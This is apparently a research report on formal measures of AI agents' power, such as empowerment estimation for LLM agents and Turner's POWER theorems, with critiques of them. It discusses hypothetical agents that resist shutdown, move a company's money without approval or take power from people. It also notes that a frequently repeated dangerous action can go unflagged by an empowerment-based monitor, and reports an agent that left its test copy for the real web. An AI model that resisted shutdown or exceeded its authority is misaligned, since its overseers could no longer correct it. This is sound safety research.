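
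### Estimating empowerment from text

An AI agent that browses the web can type almost anything, and there is no table of what each input will lead to. Song and colleagues therefore estimate the agent's influence from transcripts. The study began at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, the early project page, presents the method as a way to measure power, motivated by concern about power-seeking AI. In the May 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, they mainly argue that empowerment can stand in for an agent's general capability.

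Their measure, effective empowerment, leaves out the maximum. It uses the actions that the agent really took, with the frequencies that it really took them. For each moment in a transcript, they take the current state $s$, the action $a$ and a state $s_*$ from a random number of steps later, and they average

$$\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s, a)}{P(s_* \mid s)}.$$

If knowing the action makes the later state four times as probable, that moment contributes 2 bits.

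Leaving out the maximum brings back the problem of the agent that always sends the report. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, knowing its action adds no information about what happens next, and its effective empowerment is 0 however drastic the action is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find the same effect in a related quantity, where a person who pursues a known goal without any randomness generates no further information. Song and colleagues give their agents many different goals, which makes the agents act differently in the same state. The resulting estimates therefore depend partly on how varied those goals are.

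Text creates a further problem because two descriptions can refer to the same state. A program that counts strings treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Song and colleagues use a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A small network then shortens each list to 32 numbers.

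They then train two scoring functions to pick out the true later observation from a batch of 256, most of them from other transcripts. One function is given the current observation and the action, and the other is given only the current observation. The estimate is the average difference between their scores, which is roughly how much including the action helps. It equals effective empowerment only if certain errors in the two scores cancel, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that finite training doesn't guarantee this.

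They checked the method on two games in which they could compute the right answer directly. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in it. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a four-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Across states, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation (1 would mean that both put the states in exactly the same order). As one would intuitively expect, the scores were lowest for an agent shut in by immovable boxes, higher when there was a way out and highest when it could move the boxes.

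How well the method handles varied wording is less certain. When another model reworded the observations, the typical error in the grid was 0.05 bits, against 0.30 for direct counting. For the Tower of Hanoi, Song and colleagues report a typical error of 0.13 bits, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true average was 0.295. Those figures are hard to reconcile, and they acknowledge in the appendix that rewording the puzzle makes the estimates substantially worse. Asking a language model for the answer was even less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a definition of empowerment and statistics on the moves, overestimated it by a factor of 10 to 25.

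### Scores and success at tasks

Song and colleagues expect agents with more influence to do better on average if goals are spread evenly over the states an agent can reach. They tested this on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites, with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all now old models. In three of the four domains (GitLab, Reddit and a shop's administration pages), the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, where the agents shopped as customers, there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that difficulty reasoning about prices, rather than a lack of influence over the site, limited the agents there. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as how varied the visited pages were, reached 0.16 at best.

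The reward in these comparisons gives more credit for finishing quickly, so it doesn't depend only on how many tasks a model completes. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks, GPT-4o 15 of 106 and GPT-4o-mini 5 of 106. Yet GPT-4o had an estimated empowerment of 0.71 bits, GPT-4o-mini 0.42 and o3 0.39. o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest estimate, though it was close to GPT-4o-mini's. Someone using the estimates to find the most capable model on Reddit would have wrongly picked GPT-4o over o3.

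A second test used τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. On airline requests, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. On retail requests, where every model failed at least 93 per cent of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented a variety of invalid commands and got a variety of error messages back. The estimator counted this as empowerment because their actions determined what happened next.

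### What the high scores picked out

The same method can score a single action. In the games, legal moves that led somewhere new scored higher than illegal moves that changed nothing. The most realistic case is the test with the hidden login details, which GPT-4o passed in most of its runs when it had a memory of one previous step. Without that memory it failed in all 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

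In their summary for lay readers, Song and colleagues claim that the measure highlights moments when an agent gains unexpected access or influence, without anyone telling it what to look for. But the login was expected, because the job required it and the WebArena prompt printed in the paper names the page that lists the credentials. It was a real but benign gain in what the agent could do. The published comparison is also between valid and invalid entries, not between valid entries and ordinary clicks, so we can't tell how many false alarms a monitor would have raised.

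The scores also failed to isolate the step that mattered. Over all entries, typing a valid username averaged 0.45 bits and typing a valid password 0.21, even though a username alone gives no access. One likely reason is that an agent that types a valid username has usually found the password too, so the username predicts the access that follows without causing it. Salge and colleagues define empowerment causally and warn that an estimate from observed behaviour is sound only if nothing else influences both the action and the result. Here the agent's knowledge of the credentials may well influence both.

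Other high scores came from Qwen leaving the test copy of Reddit, which it did in 43 of 106 runs on Reddit tasks, mostly for the real site. Song and colleagues think it had mostly confused the copy with the original. They list this as a case where the measure fails, because visiting outside sites raised Qwen's score without helping it with its tasks. But it might be the study's most useful result for someone monitoring the agent for safety, since an agent that leaves its test environment is worth investigating. A necessary login, an accidental departure onto the live internet and a stream of invalid commands all raised the estimate, and a person had to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

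A better estimator wouldn't remove that difficulty. In the office example, where each action always leads to its own distinct outcome, the formula for a single action reduces to $\log_2(1/p)$, ignoring a discount that scales all the scores equally. Here $p$ is the probability that the agent takes the action. If the agent moves money without approval half the time, each transfer scores 1 bit, while a report layout it uses one time in 32 scores 5 bits. Rarer actions score higher, so a dangerous action scores lower and attracts less attention as the agent takes it more often.

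As with counting, the harm does show up if we measure the people's options instead of the agent's. Using the money transfer once cuts the people's options from 3 bits to 1.

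## POWER: average success across possible goals

POWER measures what an agent could achieve by averaging its best attainable value over many possible goals, whereas empowerment measures only how much the agent's actions determine. Turner and colleagues take the idea from philosophers who regard power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In this sense, money gives a person power because it helps with many goals, and handcuffs reduce a person's power because they hinder most of them.

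### The formula

For a state $s$ and a discount factor $\gamma$,

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the *optimal value*, the total discounted reward that the agent collects from $s$ if it follows the best policy for that goal. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions, weighting each by its probability under a distribution that the user of the measure has to choose.

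The other two parts of the formula correct faults in a plain average of optimal values. Each optimal value includes $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change, so the formula subtracts it. Optimal values also grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because later rewards are barely discounted. Without $R(s)$, the remaining rewards have the weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards and lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

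For the agent from the start of the report whose only goal was to be at R2, the best policy from START was worth 8.1 with $\gamma = 0.9$. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, which is less than 1 because the agent needs two steps to reach R2 and earns nothing on the first.

### The office agent's score

Suppose we draw the reward of every state independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The office agent's best policy is to choose the outcome with the highest reward and stay there. Its POWER is then the average of the highest of $k$ draws, where $k$ is the number of lasting outcomes it can choose from. On average, $k$ draws divide the line from 0 to 1 into $k+1$ equal gaps, so the highest draw averages

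$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

| | Lasting outcomes | POWER | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | |
| With 12 report layouts | 16 | 16/17 = 0.94 | 0.14 |
| With the money transfer | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.03 |

The layouts come out ahead, as they did under counting and empowerment, but the scale is different. An agent that is switched off has 0 bits of empowerment but a POWER of 0.5, because a randomly drawn goal gives it half the maximum reward on average. Gains from new options also shrink faster in POWER than in bits. The money transfer adds 0.033 to POWER for an agent with 4 outcomes, 0.003 for one with 16, and about one millionth for one with 1,000.

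These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If each outcome instead has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, the agent has a POWER of 0.04 before any update, 0.15 with the layouts and 0.05 with the transfer. The order is the same, but the layouts now nearly quadruple the score rather than raising it by about a sixth.

Unreliable actions reduce POWER less than they reduce empowerment. The earlier agent, whose two actions each produce the other's outcome 10 per cent of the time, has a POWER of $0.9 \times 2/3 + 0.1 \times 1/3 = 0.63$, compared with 0.67 if the actions never misfired and 0.5 if it had no control at all. The misfires therefore remove a fifth of the POWER it gains from control, but almost half of its empowerment. The smaller loss seems closer to what most people mean by power, since someone whose plans work nine times out of ten has not lost half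 their power.

POWER also takes account of what an option is good for later, without anyone having to fix the number of steps in advance. If a very patient agent had to spend the transferred money on one of 28 purchases, as in the variation in the last section, its POWER would be about 32/33, or 0.97, and the transfer would score higher than the layouts. Turner and colleagues consider not having to fix the number of steps an advantage over empowerment. In one of their examples, the empowerment of a state depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as the number of steps grows.

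### Goals that an agent could reach but won't

The optimal value assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that, oddly, this means you have the power to win the lottery, because under some policy you would choose the winning numbers. They fix this by replacing the best policy that exists with the best policy the agent knows about.

In one example, an agent has an astronomically large number of actions and must first choose between two branches. The left branch leads to two lasting outcomes, and half of the available actions lead to each. The right branch leads to three, but two of those can each be reached by only one action, and every other action leads to the third. If the agent is patient and each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the original formula gives the right branch 3/4 and the left branch 2/3. An agent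 that will never find the two rare actions effectively has only one outcome on the right, worth 1/2 on average, so it does better on the left. As the agent learns more about the whole environment, its POWER at the start rises from 1/2 when it acts at random to 3/4 when it knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, and to 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five.

A transfer that the office agent hasn't discovered therefore adds nothing to its corrected score, which stays at 0.80. The uncorrected score of 0.83 is safer to use when deciding whether to install the update, because the agent may discover the transfer later.

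### Choosing the goals

POWER ignores what an agent's options are only when the distribution over goals treats all states alike. Drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution meets this condition, but a realistic distribution over goals usually doesn't.

Hardly anyone's goals depend on the layout of a weekly report. Suppose every layout has the same reward as the plain report, while the other outcomes still have independent rewards. The agent's POWER then stays at 0.80 when the layouts are added, because none of them can have a higher reward than the plain report. The money transfer still raises POWER to 0.83, so it is now the bigger gain. This ranking is more sensible, but we got it by assuming that the layouts are alike, and a content-blind measure was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

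A realistic distribution can also hide a danger. Suppose the developers are confident that their agent places no value on moving the company's money, so they give that outcome a reward of 0 under every goal. The transfer then adds nothing to the agent's POWER. If they are wrong, the agent may have a reason to move the money, but its score won't reflect that option. A narrow distribution measures only what the agent could do for the goals we think it has. Someone who wants a warning sign probably needs a wide one, which measures what the agent could do for whoever ends up directing it, even though it treats layouts and money alike.

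### Three rooms and a vote

In the rooms from the start of the report, even draws give OFF a POWER of 1/2 and R1 a POWER of 2/3, because from R1 the agent can settle in the better of two places. L1 is in between. From L1 the agent can be in the better of its two places on every odd step, but on even steps it has to be at L1. Its POWER is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

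which is 0.59 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Empowerment based on the final state gave L1 and R1 the same score, 1 bit each. POWER separates them because it matters to the agent whether it can stay where it wants to be.

Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open from one state contain a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most permutations of the goals. The relabelling has to swap states in pairs and leave the others unchanged. Futures that are never strictly the best for any goal don't need a copy.

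In the rooms, the relabelling swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Staying at L1 becomes staying at R1, and shuttling around the left room becomes shuttling around the right one. The agent can do either from R1, and can also cross to R2 and stay there. If a goal gives L1 more POWER than R1, swapping the rewards of the two rooms gives R1 more. Each goal that favours the left room therefore has a partner that favours the right, but some goals that favour the right have no partner that favours the left.

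"Most" has a precise and modest meaning here. Any distribution over goals has a set of versions, produced by reassigning the rewards to different states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues describe these versions as voting on which state has more POWER, and the theorem guarantees that the state with more futures gets at least as many votes as the other. If the agent's goal is a single state out of the six, the vote is tied, with L1 winning for two of the possible goals, R1 winning for two, and the remaining two undecided. If the goal rewards two of the six states equally, there are 15 versions, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ R1 beats L1 by 7 to 5 with 3 ties. One of the votes that gives R1 its lead comes from the goal that rewards L2 and R2, because an agent in the right room can stay at R2, while an agent in the left room can be at L2 only every other step.

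When the distribution treats all states alike, every version on the list is the same, so the theorem holds for all of them, not just most. For other distributions, the theorem compares only two states at a time. Most versions rank R1 above L1, and most rank L1 above OFF, but these may not be the same versions, so most versions might not rank all three in that order.

### From having options to avoiding shutdown

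The theorem about POWER concerns what an agent could do, but Turner and his co-authors wanted to know what it would do. In particular, they wanted to know whether agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney lists the usual candidates for these means, which include survival, resources, information, better cognition, unchanged goals and open options, and observes that most or all of them count as seeking power.

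A companion theorem therefore covers optimal actions. In the rooms, going right is optimal for at least as many permuted goals as going left. Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. Given any one resting place, such an agent does best to end up somewhere else for most permuted goals. OFF is a resting place with no way out, so the agent tends to avoid it. The researchers expect the same in the video game Pac-Man if we keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the score with other goals, because dying leads to one final screen while staying alive keeps thousands of other futures open.

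With even draws, the long-run agent in the rooms does best by going right for 47 per cent of goals, by going left for 29 per cent and by switching itself off for 24 per cent. Shutdown is best for a smaller share of goals when the agent can reach more outcomes by staying on. If the original office agent can shut down as a fifth lasting outcome, shutdown is best for 1 goal in 5. The money transfer reduces that to 1 in 6, and the layouts reduce it to 1 in 17.

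It is hard to believe that twelve report layouts would give an agent more reason to resist shutdown than access to the company's bank account would. The calculation follows from its assumptions, so the problem must be that it treats every layout as a separate thing an agent might want. Thorstad raises a similar difficulty using the example of "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that, by the same theorems, most agents would prefer to everything else.

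An action that leads to higher POWER isn't always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals that gain a lot can raise it, whereas the share of goals for which an action is optimal counts every goal equally.

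### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad doubts that facts about permuted goals bear on behaviour at all. He imagines an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two places in the left room and 1 to each of two places in the right room. This agent will shut itself down. Swapping the values around gives agents that go left or right instead, but this agent acts only on the values it has.

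He thinks the most charitable reading is that such an agent is lucky, in that a slightly different design or training run could easily have given it one of the other versions, most of which avoid shutdown. He disputes this with an example. He can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, a crime comes out on top in three quarters of the permutations, yet his chance of becoming a criminal hardly changes.

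This argument seems right but limited. A count of permutations gives a probability only if each permutation is equally likely, and nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) says that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about how developers choose goals shows at most that they need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They note that developers may be more likely to specify some permutations than others, and that they usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

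The disagreement is therefore about training, which the theorems don't model. Thorstad expects a highly intelligent system to learn enough about morality to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, even if its training is far from perfect. As evidence that models understand such things, he reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real tools and a long task, but it does count against the idea that a system's values are as likely to be scrambled as not. The old lady case has limits too, because people share an upbringing and a biology that make robbery unattractive to most of them, and whether training does as much for AI systems is what's in dispute.

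### Agents that aren't optimal

The original theorems describe optimal agents, and no trained system of any complexity is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

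In the Pac-Man example, now with three outcomes, the agent can die, eat an apple or eat a cherry. If it maximises utility, its settings are the utilities of these outcomes. Whenever dying has the highest utility, swapping that utility with either fruit's makes the agent survive, so two thirds of the possible orderings favour survival. A rule can also be retargetable without maximising anything, such as one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. A rule that always chooses death, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

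Their main theorem turns this into a ratio. Suppose each setting that favours outcomes in a set $A$ has $n$ permuted versions that favour outcomes in a set $B$, and no two of the original settings share a permuted version. Then at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. For an office agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility, at least 4 times as many settings favour one of the four original tasks as favour shutdown. With the layouts, the ratio is 16 to 1.

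In machine learning, the setting might be the reward function that developers use in training. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained agent. They don't assume that the agent ends up wanting the reward. They argue more broadly that developers value training methods they can direct at many tasks, so the most useful methods will be retargetable, and retargetable methods tend to produce agents that keep their options open. They present as speculation the further claim that such agents would take power from people.

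This answers the complaint that real agents aren't optimal, but it only partly answers the one about permutations, because the theorem still counts settings, and developers choose them deliberately. The rule that always picks death suggests what a solution would look like. If a training process produced agents willing to be shut down, whatever task developers trained them for, it would not be retargetable away from shutdown, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Experiments will have to settle whether anyone can build such a process without losing the flexibility that makes it useful.

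Krakovna and Kramár extended this line of work to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Thorstad thinks their theorem, like the others, supports conclusions about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but doesn't directly show that agents will pursue power.

### Power for what, and over whom

The definition of POWER does not require power *over* anyone. Thorstad points out that an agent can seek it to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. The theorems imply only that an agent will often want to be in a good position to pursue its goals, whatever they are. To conclude that the agent would disempower humanity, someone has to argue that its goals call for this and that it would want power badly enough to accept that result. Thorstad thinks the theorems mainly support a later step in the argument, that an agent already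 pursuing something disastrous would resist being switched off.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine which choices a superintelligent agent would be more likely to make if its desires were drawn at random. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When it makes several choices in succession, it leans towards actions that leave it more choices later, much as the theorems about POWER would lead us to expect. But Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources or protecting its own survival. His results differ partly because he allows the agent to care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt its work to seize more computers, even if they would help it calculate faster.

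Gallow also denies that more options are always worth having. More options take longer to consider, and other people may resent someone who has far more choices than they do. Thorstad reports him as arguing that disempowering people may even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. For example, an office agent that drained the company's account might have nobody left to send reports to. So keeping options open doesn't always require taking them from others. This is less reassuring when an agent and the people around it need the same things, such as money or computers, or when people could switch the agent off.

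One party can gain power without another losing it, as Gallow notes for power in the sense of being able to pursue one's own ends. If we score the people's 8 options in the office example with the same formula, their POWER is 8/9, or 0.89. The layouts raise the agent's POWER to 0.94 and leave the people's unchanged. The transfer raises the agent's to only 0.83, but once the agent has used it, the people's falls to 0.67.

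In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proposes penalising an AI system for changing its ability to pursue other goals. He also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system an incentive to take over the world. Turner and colleagues are more cautious in the paper that introduced POWER. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that they don't yet understand if, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

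## When two options count as different

All the scores so far depend on a list of options that somebody drew up beforehand, and a different list would change the scores without changing what the agent can do. The office agent has 16 actions after the first update because we listed every new report layout separately. It has 5 after the second because we listed the money transfer once, regardless of the amount or recipient.

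### Two buses and a train

One town has only a train and another has only a blue bus. By the no-choice axiom, people in the two towns have equal freedom. Both towns then get a red bus. The independence axiom, under which adding the same option to two sets preserves their order, now gives

$$\{\text{train}, \text{red bus}\} \sim \{\text{blue bus}, \text{red bus}\}.$$

But people in the first town can choose between rail and road, while people in the second can choose only the colour of their bus.

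Pattanaik and Xu noticed this problem themselves, using cars instead of buses. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) reports that they regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result and thought that independence had to be dropped. Sen's complaint about hopping home was about a different axiom, the no-choice axiom. Someone can think the train and the blue bus equally good and still object to the tie between the two towns. Conversely, a measure of variety alone would count the prisoner's options of losing a hand, a foot or an eye as three full options, because they are very different from each other.

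Van Hees also shows that counting options assumes every pair of them is equally far apart. He replaces independence with a condition that depends on distance. If two sets offer equal freedom, adding the same new option to both adds more freedom to the set it is further from. The cardinality rule can satisfy this condition only if the equal-distance assumption holds. That assumption might be roughly true of the agent's four original tasks, but it is plainly false of twelve layouts for the same report.

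### Measuring the range

One fix is to measure how spread out the options are. The economist Klemisch-Ahlert represents each option as a point in a space. A basket of goods, for example, can be located by its quantities of flour and oil. She then takes the *convex hull* of the points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new option increases freedom only if it lies outside the hull.

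She reasons partly from repeated choices. A shopper who can take either two kilos of flour or two litres of oil each week can average one of each over a fortnight, so a mixed basket offers no new average. This reasoning is weaker for a single choice, or where averages make no sense. She suggests that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions people may express, and that permitting moderate ones adds nothing. Van Hees finds this odd, because a country that bans only far-right opinions would then have less freedom of speech than one that permits only the two extremes.

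The ranking also leaves many pairs of sets unranked, because it compares two sets only when one hull fits inside the other after sliding or mirroring. It also needs numerical coordinates, which Klemisch-Ahlert admits are hard to find for things like self-respect, and it isn't obvious what they would be for booking a meeting room. The result depends largely on who picks the axes. If the axes include the width of the report's margins but not the money that leaves the company, some layouts will extend the range and the transfer may not.

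The economists Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, propose a rule that needs less information. It uses only which pairs of options differ more than others, and it ranks each set by its most dissimilar pair. For the office agent, this rule would probably favour the transfer, since a new layout differs no more from booking a room than the plain report already did. But it might rate an action that played a trumpet through the office loudspeakers just as highly.

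The rule also depends only on the two most dissimilar options in a set. In an example with four ways to travel (walking, bicycle, car and train), walking and the train are the most dissimilar pair, so the rule counts those two alone as just as diverse as all four. Bervoets and Gravel call this the rule's biggest weakness. Breaking ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs would partly fix it.

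### Measuring distances

Pattanaik and Xu's later proposal sorts options into groups of similar ones and counts the fewest groups needed to include every option. The two buses form one group and the train another, which gives the right answer for the two towns. But the proposal ignores degrees of similarity and treats options as either similar or not. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus then offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

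He therefore tries to use degrees of difference. Of two options that could be added to a set, the one further from the set must add more freedom, and options at equal distances must add the same amount. The natural way to measure an option's distance from a set is to take its distance from the nearest member.

This answer leads to a contradiction with only four options. Take holidays in Greece of one, two, three and four weeks.

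1. Start with $\{1,4\}$. The two-week and three-week holidays are each one week from the nearest member, so $\{1,2,4\} \sim \{1,3,4\}$.
2. Start with $\{3,4\}$. The one-week holiday is two weeks from the nearest member and the two-week holiday is one week from it, so $\{1,3,4\} \succ \{2,3,4\}$.
3. By transitivity, $\{1,2,4\} \succ \{2,3,4\}$.
4. Start with $\{2,4\}$. The one-week and three-week holidays are each one week from the nearest member, so $\{1,2,4\} \sim \{2,3,4\}$, which contradicts the third step.

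The contradiction arises because the nearest member isn't the only one that matters. In the last step, the three-week holiday lies between two others, while the one-week holiday has another on one side only. Using the furthest member instead leads to a similar contradiction, and so does using a weighted mixture of the two once there are five evenly spaced options. These proofs also use the no-choice axiom and slightly different versions of the distance condition.

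Adding up the distances to all the members avoids the contradiction but gives strange results. Suppose a traveller can take a holiday of one week or three. A two-week holiday differs from each by 7 days, for a total of 14. A six-day holiday differs from the first by 1 day and from the second by 15, for a total of 16. So the six-day holiday adds more freedom than the two-week one, even though it is nearly a copy of one already on offer. Van Hees rules this out with a further axiom, under which a near-copy never adds more freedom than an option well away from all the others, but adding this axiom brings the contradictions back.

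He doesn't rule out combining freedom and diversity. His results don't apply to some measures of diversity, because they use a weaker form of independence. Another approach, by the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, adds up the values of the different attributes found in a set. Suppose road and rail travel are each worth 10 and each colour is worth 1. The two buses then score 12, and a green train with a red bus scores 22.

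That verdict is sensible, but it depends on our decision that colour hardly matters. If blue buses went to the harbour and red ones to the hospital, colour would matter because it would indicate the destination. Bervoets and Gravel, writing about biology, note that this approach requires somebody to choose and weight the relevant attributes. They doubt that experts could agree on the weights even for animals.

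### Exact copies and near copies

Exact duplicates of an action don't raise an agent's empowerment, and they don't raise its POWER either, because Turner and colleagues count futures instead of actions. But if two reports differ by one pixel, a model that records every pixel has two separate states, and it treats them as no more alike than two states that differ by the company's entire bank balance.

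Tiny differences between outcomes can produce large scores. Suppose an agent can do nothing except save one report at some moment in the next hour, and the state records the time of the save to the second. The agent can produce 3,600 different outcomes, which gives it 11.8 bits of empowerment, compared with 4 bits for the office agent with all its layouts.

A less precise sensor would lower the score, but a sensor that can't detect a shifted margin might also miss a changed digit in an account number.

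### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland shows how much can depend on near copies. In the rooms example from the start of the report, we can replace OFF with Dreamland, a closed network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, and we can assume that it can also stay where it is.

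Suppose the agent enters Dreamland at D1, and Dreamland also contains D2 and D3. If we swap R1 with D1 and R2 with D2, everything the agent can do in the right room (stay at R1, cross to R2 and stay there, or shuttle between the two) becomes something it can do in Dreamland, where it can also visit D3. Dreamland therefore contains a relabelled copy of the right room's futures, and by the same method it contains a copy of the left room's. By the theorem about POWER, D1 has at least as much POWER as either room for most permutations of the goals. Thorstad uses the companion theorem about optimal actions, which implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many permuted goals as going left or going right.

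With even draws, D1 has a POWER of $n/(n+1)$ if Dreamland has $n$ states, like the office agent with $n$ lasting outcomes. For 100 states that is 0.99, compared with 0.67 for R1 and 0.5 for OFF. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, switching itself off was best for 24 per cent of goals. Entering a Dreamland of 10 states is best for 76 per cent, and entering one of 100 states is best for 97 per cent.

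Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who argues from the theorems to a danger that AI systems will resist shutdown. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then the danger would be easy to remedy by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it, because an agent that resists shutdown could be persuaded to go there instead.

Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he thinks that accepting it means giving up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If a large network of trivial states is no more appealing than a single one, then we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state in the model.

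The second reply may weaken the argument less than Thorstad suggests. Someone could merge all the states that an agent would value equally, both inside and outside Dreamland. Dreamland would shrink to about one outcome, while the rest of the world would probably still contain many that the agent valued differently, so most permuted goals would still favour staying on. But the argument would then depend on a claim about which differences trained agents care about, which we can't get from a diagram of states and arrows. Thorstad seems right about this, since anyone can add states to a diagram.

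The office agent example can include a small version of Dreamland. Suppose shutdown can end with any one of twelve farewell screens, and the agent's other lasting outcomes are the four original tasks. With even draws, shutting down is now best for 12 goals in 16, up from 1 in 5 when shutdown always ended with the same blank screen.

### Regrouping the office agent

The twelve layouts work the same way, so suppose we treat them as one new option, sending the report in a different layout. The first update then takes the agent from 4 options to 5, as the second does. The two updates are equal in count, bits and POWER.

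| How we group the options | Agent with the layouts | Agent with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Every layout separate | 16 options, 4 bits, POWER 0.94 | 5 options, 2.32 bits, POWER 0.83 |
| All new layouts as one option | 5 options, 2.32 bits, POWER 0.83 | 5 options, 2.32 bits, POWER 0.83 |
| All new layouts as the same option as the plain report | 4 options, 2 bits, POWER 0.80 | 5 options, 2.32 bits, POWER 0.83 |
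| Every layout separate, and every sum from 1 to 1,000 euros separate | 16 options, 4 bits, POWER 0.94 | 1,004 options, 9.97 bits, POWER 0.999 |

The last row splits the transfer as finely as the first row splits the report. There seems to be no good reason to count a different margin as a new option but not a different sum of money. So the layouts had a large lead under every measure partly because the original list split the report more finely than the transfer. Either update can come out ahead, depending on how the options are grouped.

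Because POWER averages over goals, it allows a middle course between merging options and splitting them. Suppose a share $p$ of goals gives each layout its own independent reward, and the rest give all the layouts the same reward as the plain report. The agent's POWER with the layouts is then about $0.80 + 0.14p$. The layouts score higher than the transfer only if $p$ is more than about 24 per cent.

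On this approach, two options are similar to the extent that they have the same value under each goal. POWER assigns a number directly to every set of options, so it can't produce the contradictory rankings that van Hees found. But we have to know how many goals are sensitive to layout, which is a fact about what agents want.

### Tokens, messages, tool calls and effects

An agent built on a language model doesn't even have an obvious list to start from. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can write $10^{500}$ different messages of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If the state includes the full transcript, each message is a different outcome, and a single message gives the agent 1,661 bits of empowerment, whatever the message is about. The 0.32 bits that the money transfer added for the office agent would be negligible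 by comparison.

Grouping messages by meaning, much as Song and colleagues' estimator groups descriptions of states, removes differences in wording. But similar sentences can describe very different events. Records of a 100 euro payment and a 100,000 euro payment differ by three zeros, and a method that treats them as near copies will miss the most important difference, which is the amount paid.

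We could instead group actions by *tool call*, which is a request to run a particular program, such as one that books rooms. This gives a short list and matches the way companies grant permissions. But it works badly for general tools. An agent with a command line can list files or delete them, and both are calls to the same tool.

Grouping options by their effects seems closer to what we want. Two differently worded requests that book the same room would count as one option, and listing files would count separately from deleting them. But computer records are full of timestamps and log entries, so two actions almost never have exactly the same effects. Someone has to decide which parts of the record to ignore and how far to follow the consequences.

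Philosophers of action disagree about when two acts count as different. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) describes a driver who signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window. Alvin Goldman counts two acts, because extending an arm and signalling are different properties, while Donald Davidson counts one act with two descriptions. Likewise, if an agent sends one command that pays a supplier and empties the company's account, it has done one thing or several, depending on the theory.

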